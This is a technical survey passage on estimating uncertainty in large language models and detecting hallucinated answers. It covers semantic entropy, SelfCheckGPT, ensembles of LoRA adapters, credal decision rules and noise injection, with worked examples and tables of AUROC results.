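Even a perfect posterior over the weights would describe uncertainty only for a fixed question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, argue that this is too narrow for a system people use through text. An answer can also change with the user's unstated intention, the wording of the prompt and the worked examples in it. They propose calling uncertainty epistemic whenever some experiment could reduce it, whether by collecting training data or by asking the user a question.

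They measure it with the same difference of entropies as before, but with an added piece of context $C$ in place of the weights:

$$I(Y;C\mid x)=H\big[P(Y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H[P(Y\mid x,C)]\big]$$

Suppose a model answers "3 July" to "When was she born?" and "15 June" to "Her date of birth is". Every sampled adapter might give the same answer to each wording, so a weight-space method would report almost no uncertainty. Varying the wording with the weights fixed would reveal that the date is arbitrary.

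The definition also moves the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hou and colleagues had earlier treated variation across different clarifications of a question as aleatoric. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that this uncertainty is reducible, because the user can remove it by explaining what the question means. On their account, whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on which experiments are available.

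*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) considers two ways to get varied predictions from a large model: sampling its weights and averaging over different prompts. It then trains a second model to reproduce the resulting uncertainty with less computation.

This approach has two limits: the researcher has to think of each source of variation in advance, and testing every combination of wordings, examples and clarifications quickly becomes impractical. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge the view that larger models will become reliable without such methods, but reply that ordinary language will remain ambiguous and that some subjects will always have little training text.

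Du and colleagues measured how much added context, including statements that may contradict the training data, changes a model's answers about a person or place. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest using this measure, and interpret a large change as a sign of "shaky knowledge" in the weights. A false sentence about the capital of France should have little effect, while one about the botanist's birthday might change the answer completely. This method requires no posterior and tests the pretrained weights directly. However, developers also train models to rely on the documents that users supply, and such a model might accept the false sentence about France too.

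## How are varying answers turned into one uncertainty score?

Changing the random seed, the model's weights or the wording of a question produces a set of answers. A detector has to reduce that set to one number, or to a decision about whether to answer. The simplest case is sampling one model many times. With several weight settings, the researcher must also choose whether to average their probabilities at every token or only once per answer.

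### Semantic entropy

Counting different strings does not work. Ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" might use ten different wordings and all name Paris. Their entropy as strings is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, the highest value that ten samples can give. Semantic entropy counts meanings instead. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues at OATML tested it more widely in their *Nature* study. The procedure has three steps:

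1. Sample several answers to the same question, changing only the seed.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If each of the two entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts its own.
3. Estimate the probability of each group $c$ and compute the entropy over groups:

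$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\ln P(c\mid x)$$

Suppose a model answers the question about the botanist's birthday ten times, in ten different wordings. Five answers mean 3 July, three mean 15 June and two mean 1 January. These three groups have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.03 nats.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
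| Capital of France | Paris ten times | 2.30 | 0 |
| Botanist's birthday | 3 July five times, 15 June three times, 1 January twice | 2.30 | 1.03 |

The discrete version of the method uses shares like this and needs only the text of the answers. The standard version adds up the model's own probabilities for the answers in each group. Longer answers have lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token. They admit that this correction has little theoretical justification. The discrete version performed about as well as the standard one.

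Entailment has to hold in both directions because a precise answer entails a vague one but not the reverse. This requirement can cause errors. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. A language model, GPT-3.5 in most of their experiments, judges entailment, so its mistakes also affect the score.

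Ten samples can also miss an answer. If the model gives a particular date a probability of 5%, that date has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten draws.

### The 2024 results

The *Nature* study used six open models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school mathematics. The models answered in one sentence. Some of the datasets provide source passages, but the researchers withheld them because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. For each of 400 test questions per dataset, the researchers sampled ten answers to calculate the entropy and one more with very little randomness. GPT-4 marked that extra answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.

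| Detector | Average AUROC over 30 pairs of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the model's final hidden state | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning raised the AUROC by about 0.10, to between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families. Asking the model directly worked better on larger models, so Farquhar and colleagues expected that method to become more competitive as models improved.

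Longer texts need another step, because regenerating a sentence from a biography might produce one version about the person's family and another about their profession, and the difference wouldn't show whether either is true. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were wrong. For each claim, the system wrote six questions that the claim might answer, generated three new answers to each question, and averaged the semantic entropies. This average had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The main source of error was that the questions sometimes missed the point of the claim.

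### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had already found a more direct way to check long passages. Their method doesn't form groups. It generates the whole passage again, 20 times in the main experiments, and compares each sentence $r$ of the original with every new passage $S^n$:

$$\text{score}(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}d(r,S^n)$$

Here $d$ is 0 when the new passage supports the sentence and 1 when it does not. In the most accurate version, a language model decides this by answering yes or no. If 14 of the 20 new passages fail to support a sentence, the sentence scores 0.7. Another version uses less compute by having a small classifier estimate the probability of a contradiction. The version that uses the least compute only counts words and scores a sentence by its rarest word across all the passages, on the assumption that an invented name or date will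 seldom recur.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Manakul and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, in percent. On this measure, random guessing scores about the same as the share of sentences being looked for, so it would already score about 73% at finding inaccurate sentences.

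| Detector | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| Contradiction classifier | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Language model as checker | 93.4 | 67.1 |

They then replaced the 20 generated passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This made almost no difference to the language-model checker on the first task, where it scored 93.6. On the harder task of finding seriously wrong sentences in partly correct passages, the real article raised its score from 53.2 to 65.3, where chance was 29.7. Comparing a model's answers with one another is a useful substitute for a reference, but a poor one for finding serious errors in partly correct passages, where readers most need help.

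### When every sample says the same wrong thing

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers fall into one meaning group, even if they are all wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with newer models. It tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, on seven datasets, usually with ten answers per question. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share with a single meaning group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

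These shares limit what the score can achieve. A wrong answer that scores zero can at best tie with a right one, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If a share $f$ of wrong answers score zero, then

$$\text{AUROC}\leq 1-\frac{f}{2}$$

The ceiling is about 0.81 when $f$ is 39% and about 0.51 when it is 99%.

The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4. The method in the second column uses the same answers but computes an entropy directly from the similarity of each pair, without grouping them. TopK uses the probabilities of the generated tokens.

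| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA (several facts combined) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Long regulatory documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

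Semantic entropy was at chance on four of the seven datasets, partly because of how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer to a vector and grouped answers whose vectors were similar enough, rather than testing for mutual entailment. One wrong figure in a summary, or one wrong digit in a cheque amount, barely changes the vector. The graded score did much better than semantic entropy on both datasets, so GPT-5.4's answers did vary and the grouping hid it. The 99% figure therefore probably overstates how often the samples agreed. But the graded score isn't dependable either, as its AUROC on the financial summaries was only 0.468 with GPT-4.1-mini.

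Token probabilities can help when a model's answers all mean the same thing, because a model may write the same wrong date every time while giving it only a moderate probability. TopK adds the average entropy over the leading candidates for each token to the variance in confidence between answers. For GPT-5.4, only the variance was available, because the interface returned a single candidate per token. Among questions whose answers all meant the same thing, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinations than for answers without hallucinations on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for answers without hallucinations.

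Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers on both kinds of signal. Their best family ranked first or tied for first in 11 of 26 model-dataset pairs, but it needs labelled examples from the same task. With at most 200 questions per dataset, the leading method's confidence interval always overlapped with at least one other method's.

Raising the temperature setting makes sampling more random. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher values flatten them. On HotpotQA, raising the temperature reduced the share of questions with a single group from 89% to 79%, and the classifiers improved. On AmbigQA, they got much worse, with the average AUROC falling from 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.461 at 1.2. Some of the variation in AmbigQA answers is legitimate. For example, a model can correctly answer 6, 7, 12 or 15 when asked how many people sit on a criminal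 jury, depending on the jurisdiction.

Rewording the question is another way to break up false agreement. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated three paraphrases of each question and eight answers to each paraphrase. They also replaced the grouping step with a combination of exact matching, vector similarity and entailment. With Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, the two changes together raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.817 to 0.887. Better grouping generally produced most of the gain. Paraphrasing alone raised the AUROC in three of six tests and lowered it in the other three, for example from 0.766 to 0.751 with Llama3-8B on SQuAD without the passages.

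### Pooling answers from different models

A model that gives the same wrong birthday every time may still disagree with models trained on other data. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) use this disagreement by dividing a fixed total of 40 answers equally among several models. They group the answers, take the largest group as the team's answer and compute the entropy over the whole pool. The semantic entropy is zero if one model answers 3 July all 40 times, but $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, if four models give ten answers each and each model repeats a different date. Pooling answers across models comes closer than any comparison of adapters to testing whether another pretraining run would have produced a different answer, although the models also differ in design.

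The experiments covered 11 tasks and 15 models with 6 to 141 billion weights. The main results come from 586 teams of strong models with similar abilities. The table shows the relative change compared with having one team member generate all 40 answers.

| Compared with | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best member | +1.3% | +1.8% |
| Median member | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Worst member | +9.7% | +18.8% |

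The improvement over the best member is small, but 92% of these teams achieved one, and users often don't know which member is best. When Till and colleagues selected teams only for similar ability, not for strength, 68% had a higher AUROC than their best member. Weak models often disagree with a correct answer, which raises its entropy and makes it look doubtful. Strong models benefit more from being combined, possibly because they repeat their errors more consistently when sampled alone.

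The AUROC figures reflect differences in the answers as well as in the detectors, because a team's entropy is scored on the team's own majority answers, which differ from those of any single member. All the tasks have multiple-choice or mathematical answers, which a program could group exactly, and none asks for a free-text fact such as a birthday. Pooling also fails when several models have learned the same falsehood from similar web pages and outvote the one model that has the fact right.

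### How the marking changes the result

Every AUROC in this field depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many papers have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference answer share in the same order, then combines the shared fraction of each text into one score. A common rule is to count an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3.

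This rule can mislabel simple answers. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" counts as a hallucination because only one of its six words matches, which gives it a score of 0.29. The wrong date "3 June 1851" counts as correct when the reference is "15 June 1851", because two of its three words match and it scores 0.67.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested what this does to published detectors. They collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question sets and marked them with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Three people also marked 200 of Mistral's answers, from a sample that included many on which the two methods disagreed. People considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that the judge marked wrong. Each method identified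 96% of the answers that people considered wrong.

The table gives AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens are on average. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states vary between sampled answers.

| Detector | Marked by ROUGE-L | Marked by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
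| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Perplexity's score fell by 31% from the original 0.852, enough to turn an apparently good detector into a poor one. The paper gives the fall as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Semantic entropy was more stable. Its average score over the three datasets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 on Llama.

Length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE-L marks long answers as wrong, so any detector whose score rises with length will appear to find errors. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.89 on Mistral. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the content, the AUROC on NQ-Open under ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

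Length also gives some information about correctness, since wrong answers tended to be longer even when the judge marked them. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.721 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. A word count may therefore capture much of what a complicated detector finds, so new methods should be required to outperform it.

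The judge can also introduce bias, because Janiak and colleagues count a refusal as a hallucination. A model that says "I don't know" ten times has a semantic entropy of zero, so this rule would count its honest refusals as errors that semantic entropy missed. The sentence-length results in the *Nature* study do not have the ROUGE problem, because GPT-4 marked the answers and the researchers checked its marking against human judgments.

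### Averaging over several weight settings

The theory behind these scores was first developed for ensembles of several models. *MARS* (2024) notes that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar reduced the ensemble to a single model because large models take a lot of compute to run. LoRA adapters make it practical to use several weight settings again. The software must then combine the probabilities from those settings, and *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) distinguishes two ways to do this.

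Answer-level averaging computes the probability of the complete answer under each setting and then takes the mean. Token-level averaging takes the mean at every token and multiplies the results:

$$P_{\text{answer}}(s\mid x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x,\theta_k)$$

$$P_{\text{token}}(s\mid x)=\prod_i\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x,\theta_k)$$

Suppose a two-token answer, "3" followed by "July", is scored under two settings of the weights. Setting A gives each token a probability of 0.9, and setting B gives each 0.1. Multiplying the token probabilities within each setting and then averaging across settings gives an answer-level average of $(0.81+0.01)/2=0.41$. Averaging each token's probability across settings and then multiplying gives a token-level average of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$.

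Suppose that the only alternatives are "15" for the first token and "June" for the second, and that each setting's choice of month does not depend on the day.

| Answer | Setting A | Setting B | Answer-level average | Token-level average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 15 June | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 3 June | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 15 July | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

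Token-level averaging gives a combined probability of 0.5 to 3 June and 15 July, dates that neither setting favours, because it treats every token as if the software had picked a new setting at random. Answer-level averaging keeps one setting for the whole answer. In effect, it also updates the weight of each setting after each token. Once the first token is "3", setting A is nine times as likely as B to be the source, so the probability of "July" rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

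The choice also affects the measured disagreement. With whole answers, the predictive entropy in this example is 1.16 nats and the expected entropy is 0.65, so the mutual information is 0.51. Adding the mutual information at the two tokens, averaging with equal weights at each, gives 0.74 nats. This sum counts the same disagreement twice and exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is the most uncertainty there can be about which of two equally plausible settings is correct.

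Malinin and Gales say that only the answer-level average is fully consistent with their definition of uncertainty about a sequence, but token-level averaging produced slightly better output in their experiments. With ten English-to-German translation models, it scored 30.1 on BLEU, a word-overlap measure of translation quality, against 29.9 for answer-level averaging. With six speech recognizers, it reduced the word error rate on clear recordings from 4.5% to 4.2%. They suspect this is because the search for the best output works token by token. These results measure output quality, so they don't show that the token-level numbers better describe what the settings disagree about.

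An exact calculation is impossible in either case because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers, so the software has to estimate the entropy from samples. A fair estimate of the mutual information requires sampling answers from each setting separately. Malinin and Gales also use a version that needs less computation, which samples from the averaged model and adds up the disagreement at each token, but they note that it does not approach the true value as the number of samples grows.

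Their translation results show why the effort can be worthwhile. Given a French sentence, the English-to-German system often copied it to the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower on French than on English, and it detected unfamiliar input with an AUROC of only 0.22 to 0.27. The models were all confident but agreed less closely, so measures of their disagreement did better. The low-compute estimate of mutual information reached 0.65, and a related measure that compares each model with the average in the opposite direction had the best result, 0.80.

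### Disagreement about meanings

Disagreement between weight settings needs the same correction for wording as entropy does. If setting A always answers "3 July" and setting B always answers "July 3rd", the mutual information over strings is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two settings, although they give the same date. Farquhar and colleagues mention that mutual information could take the place of entropy in a measure of semantic uncertainty. To compute it, the software pools the answers from all the settings, groups them once by meaning, and works out the probability $P_k(c)$ that setting $k$ gives to each group. With $\bar P$ as the average of these distributions, the disagreement is

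$$I(c;\theta\mid x)=H\big[\bar P\big]-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H\big[P_k\big]$$

Suppose the ten answers about the botanist came from two adapters, five from each. One adapter answered 3 July every time. The other answered 15 June three times and 1 January twice. The pooled entropy is still 1.03 nats. The adapters' own entropies are 0 and 0.67, which average 0.34, so the mutual information is 0.69. If both adapters had given the three dates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pooled entropy would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero.

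The pooled entropy that Till and colleagues use for their teams corresponds to the first term alone, so it mixes disagreement between the models with doubt that they share. Subtracting the second term would isolate the disagreement, but this takes several samples from each setting, because a setting sampled only once appears perfectly certain. If two adapters each split their answers evenly between two dates, single samples from them would differ half the time by chance, and the estimated disagreement would average 0.35 nats when the true value is zero.

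### The credal rule

Mutual information is still a single number, and someone has to decide how high is too high. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, propose a rule that needs no such threshold. It keeps the range of probabilities that a group of LoRA adapters gives to each answer $a$:

$$\underline P(a)=\min_k P_k(a),\qquad \overline P(a)=\max_k P_k(a)$$

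The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower bound is greater than every other answer's upper bound. Otherwise, it returns all the answers whose upper bound is at least the largest lower bound. The name comes from the credal set, which contains every weighted average of the adapters' distributions. Any weighted average stays within the range of the adapters' probabilities, so when the system returns a single answer, that answer is the most probable one under any weighting.

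In the example below, there are three adapters and three dates.

| Date | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35–0.70 | 0.55 |
| 15 June | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.32 |
| 1 January | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.13 |

An ordinary ensemble would answer 3 July, with a probability of 0.55. The credal rule rules out 1 January but returns both other dates, because the lower bound for 3 July (0.35) is below the upper bound for 15 June (0.45). If adapter 3 had given the dates probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, the lower bound for 3 July would be 0.55 and the highest upper bound for any other date would be 0.30, so the rule would return only 3 July.

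The rule is cautious when there are more than two answers. Suppose one adapter gives three dates probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Both favour the first date, but its lower bound of 0.40 is below the second date's upper bound of 0.45, so the system returns a set. Adding adapters can widen the ranges but never narrow them, and one badly trained adapter may be enough to keep the system from choosing a single answer.

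But the rule can also lead the system to commit to an answer that is probably wrong. If all the adapters have the same distribution, the rule picks the most probable answer, however low its probability. For example, if every adapter gave 3 July a probability of 0.4% and each of the other days slightly less, the system would commit to 3 July. Like mutual information, the rule does not account for uncertainty that the adapters share.

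The width of the ranges also depends on how the adapters were made. Manchingal and colleagues vary the adapters' ranks, learning rates, training samples and the parts of the network they modify. They describe the result as a sensitivity analysis over choices that the data do not determine. It is not a sample from a posterior, and different variations would give different bounds.

For a multiple-choice question, the software can apply the rule to the first token of the answer. In free text, this may keep it from committing to an answer the adapters agree on, because one adapter might begin with "Paris" and another with "The capital". Manchingal and colleagues therefore apply the rule to the meanings of complete answers. Their search scores each finished answer by the lowest probability any adapter gives it, and keeps extending a partial answer as long as at least one adapter gives it a probability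 no lower than the best score so far. The search can safely drop other partial answers, because adding tokens never makes an answer more probable.

The software records each finished answer's probability under every adapter, uses the adapters to group the answers by meaning, and adds up the probabilities within each group. The search does not generate every possible answer. If the finished answers account for 0.85 of an adapter's probability, the remaining 0.15 could belong to any meaning, so the method adds it to that adapter's total for every group before taking the upper bounds. An incomplete search can therefore make the system less likely to commit to an answer, but cannot make it commit too soon.

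## How well do weight-space scores detect wrong answers?

Early evidence was mixed. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, studied systems that caption images or turn structured data into sentences. More uncertain predictions were more likely to be hallucinations, and epistemic uncertainty was a better indicator of hallucination than aleatoric or total uncertainty. When they changed the search for an output to avoid uncertain wording, hallucinations fell, but standard quality scores also fell somewhat.

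Verma, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing LLM Hallucinations Using Epistemic Neural Networks*, had less success with an epinet, a small add-on network that imitates an ensemble. They attached one to Llama-2-7B and trained it on about 67,000 tokens, the most their software could load. They tested it on TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The system chose the single best answer 31.2% of the time without the epinet, 31.3% after one round of training, 25.1% after 50 and 27.3% after 100. They blamed the decline on overfitting. They measured whether the epinet improved the answers, not whether its disagreement flagged wrong ones, so the experiment is weak evidence about detection. Models also tend to repeat common misconceptions whatever the seed, so disagreement may miss these errors.

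### Four adapters against four samples

In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024) compared two weight-space methods, a LoRA ensemble of four adapters and a BatchEnsemble of four members, with an equal number of answers sampled from one model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions and tested it on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. For each method, they trained classifiers to predict from its entropies whether an answer was wrong.

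The classifiers' reported scores are plain accuracy, so the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. The last column of the table estimates this baseline from each language model's accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Method | MMLU questions answered correctly | Detection accuracy | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA ensemble | 44.6 | 73.9 | 55.4 |
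| Four samples from one model | 56.3 | 69.6 | 56.3 |
| BatchEnsemble | 56.7 | 68.0 | 56.7 |

The LoRA ensemble was the best detector, but its accuracy was nearly 12 points lower than a single model's. Arteaga and colleagues attribute the drop to strong weight decay on the adapters, which may also have made the ensemble members more varied. Better detection is of little use if it comes from making the model less accurate. Some of the additional errors may also have been easy to detect, which could have raised the ensemble's detection score.

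The LoRA ensemble's 4.3-point lead over sampling is also uncertain, because with at most 1,000 test questions it is only about twice its standard error. Arteaga and colleagues tried five types of classifier and reported the best result for each method, which favours methods whose results vary a lot. When every method used logistic regression, the LoRA ensemble scored 71.1%, sampling 69.6% and BatchEnsemble 68.0%.

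Arteaga and colleagues gave their classifiers predictive entropy and expected entropy. They left out mutual information because adding it made the classifiers less accurate. Mutual information is the difference between those two entropies, so it added no new information, and the experiment does not show how useful disagreement is on its own.

BatchEnsemble did much better in a second test, with 97.8% against 92.5% for the LoRA ensemble and 92.1% for sampling. Every question came with a passage that did not contain the answer. The models had learned to reply "I don't know" in such cases, and any other reply counted as a hallucination, so a program could have found every hallucination by checking whether the reply was "I don't know". The high scores show that entropy differs between refusals and invented answers, which are much easier to tell apart than right and wrong answers.

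In a third test, models trained only on answerable questions were given unanswerable ones. All the methods scored between 61.9% and 63.3%.

### Weight uncertainty while writing

Disagreement can also guide the choice of an answer. Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates several outputs and returns the one that is most similar to the rest:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y'}\sum_{y}u(y,y')$$

Here $u$ measures the similarity between two texts. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, generate the outputs from several weight settings instead of one. They keep the number of comparisons the same, so they test four settings with ten outputs each against one setting with 40.

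Researchers fine-tuned adapters on Gemma-2B with IVON, an optimizer that learns a variance for each weight, and checked for hallucinations with two automatic measures. LaBSE compares the meaning of a translation with that of the original sentence. FactCC uses a classifier to judge whether a summary is consistent with the article. Higher scores are better on both.

| Weight settings | LaBSE, English to German | LaBSE, Turkish to English | FactCC, news summaries |
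|---|---|---|---|
| One, trained with AdamW | 83.5 | 76.0 | 27.5 |
| One, the mean of the IVON posterior | 83.5 | 77.1 | 23.6 |
| Four samples from one IVON posterior | 84.0 | 77.8 | 26.1 |
| Four separate IVON runs | 84.2 | 77.6 | 27.4 |

The translation gains are small but consistent. For summaries, using several weight settings did better than using IVON's mean, but no better than ordinary training with AdamW. The one clear improvement over AdamW came from comparing outputs only with others from the same weight setting, which raised the FactCC score of the four separate runs to 32.9.

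For smaller translation models trained from scratch, ensembles sampled from a single posterior did not consistently outperform one model with the same compute, but ensembles of separately trained models did. Daheim and colleagues found that ensembles gained more when their members' outputs varied more. These results fit the argument that one Gaussian covers only the region around one solution.

Their abstention test is closer to error detection. The system adds up the similarities between all its outputs for a sentence and declines to translate when the total is low. With ancestral sampling, which draws each token according to the model's probabilities, a single model worked well, several weight settings worked better, and separate training runs worked best. With beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs, the single model failed completely, because beam search tends to return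 near-copies of one sentence whether or not the translation is good. Using different weight settings restored some variety. A posterior therefore helps less when a system already samples freely than when it always looks for the most probable text.

The test used models with around 100 million weights. It scored the quality of translations from German, so it shows how uncertainty relates to poor translation, not to invented facts.

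### Random noise in a finished model

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* avoids the time needed to train several adapters by adding noise to a model that is already trained. For each answer, the method draws one vector of random numbers between zero and a maximum $\alpha$, adds it to the internal signals in roughly the top third of the layers, and keeps it fixed until the answer is complete. The detector then computes the entropy over ten final answers. The baseline also uses ten answers from the same model but adds no noise, so the noise is almost the only difference between the two.

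The table gives AUROCs without and with noise. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, CSQA contains multiple-choice common-sense questions, and TriviaQA contains factual questions that the model must answer from memory.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
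| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

Noise never made detection worse, but it helped most on questions that required reasoning. With Llama-3.2-3B, the gain was 0.062 on GSM8K and 0.011 on TriviaQA. Across the six models, the TriviaQA gains ranged from zero to 0.019. The paper suggests that noise accumulates over the many steps of a worked solution, while a trivia answer is only a few words long. Confabulated facts are more like trivia answers than arithmetic mistakes, so the smaller TriviaQA gains are the relevant ones here.

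Tuning also accounts for some of the gains. The paper used validation questions to choose $\alpha$ from six values for each model and dataset, but fixed the sampling temperature at 0.5 in the main comparison. When it instead set the noise on Llama-3.2-3B to a fixed share of the signal's strength for all three datasets, the gain on GSM8K fell from 0.062 to 0.034, while the gain on TriviaQA barely changed. However, a separate sweep on GSM8K shows that noise can provide a benefit that a higher temperature does not.

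The paper presents the noise as a stand-in for the posterior over weights. It shows that adding a random number to a row of weights has much the same effect as shifting that row's output, and argues that a posterior based on trillions of tokens should concentrate near the trained weights. Both points are reasonable, but the noise is still not a posterior.

A posterior depends on the training data, but this distribution uses none. Its width is the value that best detects errors on the validation questions. For Llama-2-7B, the chosen maximum noise was 0.07 for mathematics, 0.03 for common sense and 0.09 for trivia, although the model and its training data were the same each time. The width also doesn't depend on how well the data determine each weight. The injected noise is never negative, which puts the trained weights at the edge of the distribution instead of its centre, although noise centred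 on zero worked nearly as well.

Adding noise is better described as a sensitivity test. The noise probably changes an answer mainly when two candidates are almost equally likely, which may or may not be because the training data were sparse. In a control that supports this reading, shuffling the worked examples in the prompt without adding noise raised Llama-3.2-3B's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.774 to 0.783, almost as much as noise did. Using both gave 0.792. A detector can be useful without being Bayesian, but these gains are not evidence that a posterior over weights detects missing knowledge.

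### Posteriors, ensembles and semantic entropy side by side

The credal study by Manchingal and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of the main approaches. They trained five adapters per task for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and reused the OpenBookQA adapters for the ARC-Challenge questions. They used 250 test questions in each open-ended setting and 500 in each multiple-choice setting.

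The single-model scores came from the base model without adapters. They included the entropy of its first answer token and semantic entropy over 16 sampled answers. The researchers built the Laplace posterior around the first of the five adapters and drew 20 weight settings from that posterior. For the ensemble, they averaged the adapters' first-token probabilities. The credal score is one minus the lowest probability that any adapter gives to the chosen answer.

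These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers with Gemma-2-9B. The questions in CoQA form a conversation about a passage. "Closed book" means the model gets no passage.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, closed book | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model entropy | 0.786 | 0.850 | 0.729 | 0.866 | 0.762 |
| Semantic entropy (entailment) | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.723 | 0.535 | 0.530 |
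| Laplace, Kronecker factors | 0.812 | 0.845 | 0.792 | 0.931 | 0.819 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.789 | 0.924 | 0.805 |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.777 | 0.944 | 0.834 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.723 | 0.787 | 0.706 | 0.941 | 0.815 |
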